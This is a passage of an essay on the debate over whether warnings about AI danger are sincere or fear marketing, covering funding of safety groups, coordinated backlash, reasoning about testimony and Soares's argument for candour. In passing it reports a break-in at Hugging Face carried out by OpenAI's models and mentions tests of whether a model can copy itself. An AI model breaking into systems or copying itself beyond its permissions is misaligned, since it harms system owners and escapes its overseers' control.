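Sacks thinks AI companies are using fear to bring rules about. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes nearly the reverse accusation, that they are using it to defend themselves against rules. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated systems already in use. He writes that tobacco companies sowed doubt about the evidence when regulation threatened them, whereas AI companies flood the discussion with future risks. Both accounts could be right if the companies want distant rules in place of immediate ones, but their lobbying records would be better evidence of that than their warnings.

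### Warnings as a funded campaign

Sacks has since turned his criticism to advocates outside the companies. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had also questioned safety groups' motives. In The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments, accuses the movement of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

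Some of the evidence concerns money. The Dossier reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the protest campaign Irreplaceable presents itself as grassroots but offers organisers $2,000 a week, names no donors and employs a strategist who also works at the Center. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, finds many links between effective altruism and the leaders and funders of the two non-profits that helped AI company employees organise an open letter in July.

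Critics can fairly complain that Irreplaceable doesn't disclose its donors, because people should be able to find out who pays for a campaign. But people who share a fear will fund and hire one another whether or not they are plotting, so personal ties are weak evidence of a plot. The Stanford Review alleges a premeditated effort that exploited the Hugging Face break-in, yet OpenAI's own models carried out the break-in.

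Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked the same question about the other side. He collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. Each became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the posts came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups affiliated with the industry. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, so he has a stake in the dispute. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and that some of their most active critics have no known ties to the industry. Because he looked for accounts attacking safety groups, he can't say what share of all scepticism comes from people with money at stake. A post as widely read as Coxon's could also provoke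 a sudden backlash without coordination.

### Why neither way of replying works simply

Evidence about AI doesn't answer a claim about motives. If an advocate responds to Serazio by describing the Hugging Face break-in, Serazio can accept every detail and say that a frightening true story sells AI at least as well as a false one. In September the news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on the threat from AI. Nate Soares argued that the threat was real. Paris Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Marx could be right about investors even if Soares is right about the threat.

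Changing the frame can make the suspicion worse. The Straits Times column observed that executives had moved on from extinction to lost jobs and cyberattacks, and saw this as a newer sales pitch. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when companies say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people see little sign of it in their own experience, and when companies say that future AI will be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. Campaigners with no product to sell face the same suspicion. When Humans First, a group that lobbies for AI rules, appointed a conservative activist to lead it, The Dossier called her window dressing for the same donors.

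An advocate does better to answer the question about motives directly. He can say who pays him, then ask what an honest person in his position would do differently. If the critic would take warnings, silence and calls for regulation all as signs of greed, nothing the advocate does can count for or against the charge. But many critics have a good answer, that an honest executive would stop building the technology. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Amodei replies that less careful competitors would then get there first, a claim people can reasonably dispute. Coxon doesn't need this defense because he stopped building the technology.

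### When motives are evidence

Whether a concern is valid doesn't depend on the motives of the person raising it. A roofer who finds a leak will earn money from fixing it, but that doesn't affect whether the ceiling is wet. The Daily Wire made a similar point after Coxon resigned, saying that people should take the concerns seriously even if those raising them had bad motives. Anyone able to examine the argument should do so, regardless of who is making it.

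Most people can't examine the evidence for AI risk themselves, because they lack the time or the training and some of the evidence is inside companies that work with unreleased models. They have to treat a warning as testimony. The value of that testimony depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. He guesses that an executive would warn about it 80% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the warning is good for business either way. His odds start at 1 to 9, and he multiplies them by 80/60, so the executive's warning should raise his estimate only to about 13%. He guesses that a researcher would give up her job and shares to issue the same warning 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time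 if it weren't, so her warning alone should raise his estimate from 10% to 25%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a bad motive affects a warning's value as evidence. If the executive would have given the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, it is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10%. The estimate should fall only if the executive is more likely to give the warning when there is no danger. So a listener who decides that the warnings are pure marketing has a reason to ignore them, but no reason yet to think that AI is safe. He should discount what Sacks and Ng say for their interests in the same way.

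Sincere researchers can also be wrong. Some would resign over a danger that didn't exist, perhaps after years among colleagues who believed in it, and the listener has to allow for them in the 10% figure. Seymour would put Coxon in that group.

### Whether the listener would feel misled

Suspicion is most reasonable when a speaker has hidden something. The moral objection to reframing is that an advocate who picks arguments for their effect may do this, by persuading people with reasons that aren't his own. Rawls asked speakers to say when they don't share a premise, but the problem here is that the speaker withholds a reason he does hold.

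No speaker can say everything, so the objection to reframing needs a test for when an omission is misleading. One test is whether the listener would have weighed the argument or the proposal differently had they known the speaker's main reason. Whether the listener would feel misled is a less reliable guide, because people sometimes take offence at nothing or forgive a trick because they like the cause.

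An advocate who fears extinction might speak to a trade union only about jobs. He is lying if he doubts that AI will eliminate many jobs. Even if he believes it and everything he says may be true, the union will assume that he shares its goals. Suppose that months later he gives up the retraining money in a bill to save the tests of whether a model can copy itself. The members would have good reason to feel misled, because they could have predicted how he would use their support if they had known his main reason for seeking it. Leaving out his fear of extinction would be easier to defend if he had been giving a lecture on automation and had asked them for nothing.

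An advocate who discusses both jobs and extinction passes the test if he is clear about which matters more to him. He can still begin with jobs, as the script in the dial tests did. The union can then decide to work with him on one subject and not the other. But if he spends fifty minutes on jobs and mentions extinction only briefly at the end, he will give people the wrong idea of his priorities.

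It is harder to judge whether putting the argument in engineering terms is honest. Asking whether a company should install a system that nobody can reliably correct plainly states the loss-of-control claim. If a listener asks whether this means AI taking over, the advocate can say yes, and she has no reason to complain. But the reframing is dishonest if the advocate chose the words so that she wouldn't recognise the claim, which is what worried commenters on Thane Ruthenis's proposal.

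Words that sound neutral can also hide a premise. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, doubts that superhuman AI is coming but rejects the idea that people who fear it are frauds. He argues that people who think such AI is inevitable shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, and that words like "safety" let everyone agree without discussing whether it is. An advocate whose engineering argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is now should therefore say so.

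Critics can fail the test too. Someone who hears Sacks defend start-ups may weigh his argument differently after learning that he is a venture capitalist.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) asks advocates not only to avoid deception but to name what they think is the real problem, plainly and often, even if they work in policy. By Soares's standard, someone who fears superintelligence but talks to a senator only about biological weapons has failed, even if the senator wouldn't feel misled. Soares has an interest here, since the post also asks readers to pre-order his book.

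His reasons are partly psychological. Listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages them to treat it as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence killing everyone, and thought this could begin within three years.

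Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too mild to make sense. He thinks politicians expected people who feared that everyone might die to ask for more than annual reports, so they looked for another motive and decided that the bill was regulatory capture. If he is right, reframing helped create the suspicion that Sacks later voiced, but Soares admits that the evidence fits both accounts.

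Soares also cites the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, so the praise comes from a small and favourable sample. Later events have helped his case. According to Mowshowitz, after Coxon resigned, about six members of Congress came to a meeting Soares had arranged with one of them. But they had also had two months to hear about the Hugging Face break-in, so candour can't fully explain the attendance.

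A commenter who had spent a year at PauseAI described the group's attempts to recruit people without mentioning extinction. The commenter had hoped that people who joined for other reasons would later come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. Its campaigns about copyright got little attention. Appeals about art and copyright differ from appeals about jobs and children, but the experience is evidence against assuming that a more familiar subject will recruit more people.

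### What candour costs

Most people who argued with Soares agreed that people shouldn't hide their beliefs. One asked who would have switched to supporting SB 1047 if it had been stronger, and thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation.

Audiences also differ in what they find obvious. One commenter speaks differently to people who agree, people who disagree and people who have never considered the matter. If a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether he thinks they are idiots and not feel able to say they disagree. Soares accepted this and said he didn't want anyone to feign certainty.

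A speaker may also have several sincere reasons for concern. Many people who warn about biological weapons really do fear them, and can also fear losing control of AI. Soares suspects that some of them choose the subject they expect audiences to accept most readily. Like Ng's claim, this is a guess about motives, and Soares would need the same kind of evidence to support it.

Being honest doesn't require being blunt. A commenter who contrasted a 25% chance of disaster with a much higher one said he couldn't honestly say that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because stopping it badly might make things worse. He compared such a statement to Iranian leftists saying the same about the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

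In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht fears the consequences of a successful loud campaign because he thinks safety advocates would be unable to control the movement they had created. In the discussion of Soares's post, one reader wanted to call people who work at AI companies evil and ostracise them. Others answered that this would end conversations with people who might still change their minds. Soares had asked people to speak plainly about the danger and said they could do so politely.

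Candour may not remove doubts about motives either. Hubinger said plainly what he believed, but according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his post, which came weeks before Anthropic's share sale, for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. An academic with no shares to sell could have written the same words and met less suspicion.
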